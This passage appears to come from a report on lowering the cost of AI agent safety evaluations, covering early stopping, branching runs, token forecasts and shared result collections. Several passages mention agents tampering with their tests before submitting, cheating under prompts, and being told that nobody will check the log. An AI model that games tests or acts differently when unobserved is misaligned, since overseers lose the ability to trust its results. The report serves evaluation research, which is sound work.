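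Safety groups that train their own models face similar limits. In a replay of pretraining experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol saw the first fifth of every run in a set and chose one to finish. This used about two thirds less computation than finishing every run, and the results were close to the best available. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which small groups are more likely to do, its choices were no better than continuing the runs that were already ahead. No method reliably identified runs that would fail.

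Stopping runs early is especially risky when the behavior comes late, as when an agent tampers with its tests just before submitting its work. Cheng and colleagues prove that unfinished runs give no information about the outcome if the deciding event can come at the last step. Suppose a group plans 100 runs and can afford to finish 20. Finishing 20 at random guarantees a typical error of about 10 points, and by the paper's formula, no way of choosing which runs to continue can guarantee an error below about 8.

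A group can stop some runs early without biasing its results if it chooses them partly at random. Suppose 100 runs would cost $10 each, and 60 look hopeless after the first $5. The group continues a random 15 of the 60 and counts each of them four times. This saves $225 of the $1,000, and the estimated rate of tampering is still correct on average, but it is noisier. If 4 of the 60 would have ended in tampering, the group will see about one of them, and could easily see none or two.

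Better cost forecasts may bring smaller savings. *TokenCast* (2026) predicts how many tokens an agent will use during a run, accounting for later calls costing more as the agent's history grows. In a replay of recorded runs, a budget rule based on these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit while completing as many runs. A live agent might behave differently, and the forecasts need some recorded runs from each new kind of task to work well.

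Another way to shorten runs is branching, in which the researcher saves an agent's history and sandbox partway through a run, then continues several times from that point. This is the agent version of resampling a reasoning trace. Suppose the first half of a $10 run costs only $3 because the history is still short. Running the first half once and the second half twice, once for each condition, costs $17 instead of $20. With ten endings, the cost is $73 instead of $100. Branching also makes the comparison between conditions less noisy, because the endings share everything before the branch.

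These savings are calculated, not measured, but the procedure itself works. Feng and colleagues, for example, continued failed agent runs from a corrected step. Branching suits a change that comes late in a run, such as a message in turn 50 saying that nobody will check the log, but it can't test a warning in the starting prompt. Endings that share a beginning also aren't independent, so ten endings from one run give a less precise estimate than ten separate runs.

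The largest saving would come from using runs with a small token budget to predict what an agent can do with a large one. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods for it. The difficulty is that the prediction is less precise than the same number of full-budget runs. In AISI's earlier illustration, success rose from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If the rise is linear in the logarithm of the token limit, the rate at 10 million is 17.5%. A researcher who made 100 runs with a 10-million-token limit and extended the line to 50 million would predict 30%, with a 95% interval of about ±13 points, compared with ±9 points from 100 runs with the full limit.

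That calculation assumes the line stays straight, and it may not. *When Agents Slow Down* tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens rose to a peak and then declined. A line fitted to the early part of such a curve could underestimate later improvement, and one fitted to the steepest part would overestimate it. Until someone shows that these forecasts work on new models, a group that needs to know what an agent can do with 50 million tokens has to pay for at least some runs of that length.

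### Reusing other people's runs

Many groups pay for nearly the same baseline runs because earlier results are available only as a single score in a paper. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and public collection for test results. Each record lists who ran the test, the model, the settings and how the score was calculated. It can also include every prompt, answer and tool call. Converters translate the logs of three common testing programs, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, so contributors don't have to retype anything.

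By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results from 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agents, reasoning and repeated runs.

Using a published baseline can save more than half the cost of a comparison. Detecting a 10-point difference from a rate near 50% normally takes about 390 runs in each condition, or $1,560 in total at $2 per run. If a very large published baseline gives one of the two rates almost exactly, the new condition needs only about 196 runs, or $392, because only the new rate still has significant random error.

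Reusing published runs works only if the runs are comparable, and the records often lack the details needed to check. Across the 31 formats in the collection, an average of only 23% of records gave the temperature or the output limit. LLaMA 65B, an older model, scored 63.7 with one testing program and 48.8 with another on the same benchmark. A 15-point difference between programs would hide most of the effects that safety researchers look for. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that one official run had used different examples and that a model's official answers in another were blank.

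Rerunning part of the baseline is a sensible precaution. Another 196 runs would give 80% power to detect a 10-point mismatch and bring the total to $784, which is still half the cost of starting from scratch.

Hugging Face argues that if each expensive result served two groups, the field would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. It gives no calculation, and sharing each result between two groups would halve the bill, which the middling-difficulty filter already roughly does at the low end. But the two savings multiply, and the filter depends on published results for each task.

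Full transcripts are more valuable to safety researchers than scores, because other groups can search them for behaviors that the original researchers never considered. Grading 20,000 published agent runs at 10 cents each costs $2,000, while repeating the runs at $2 each would cost $40,000. Researchers can use the transcripts to measure how often agents cheated under the original prompts, but they need new runs to find out whether a new warning would have stopped the cheating or what a model released last week would do.
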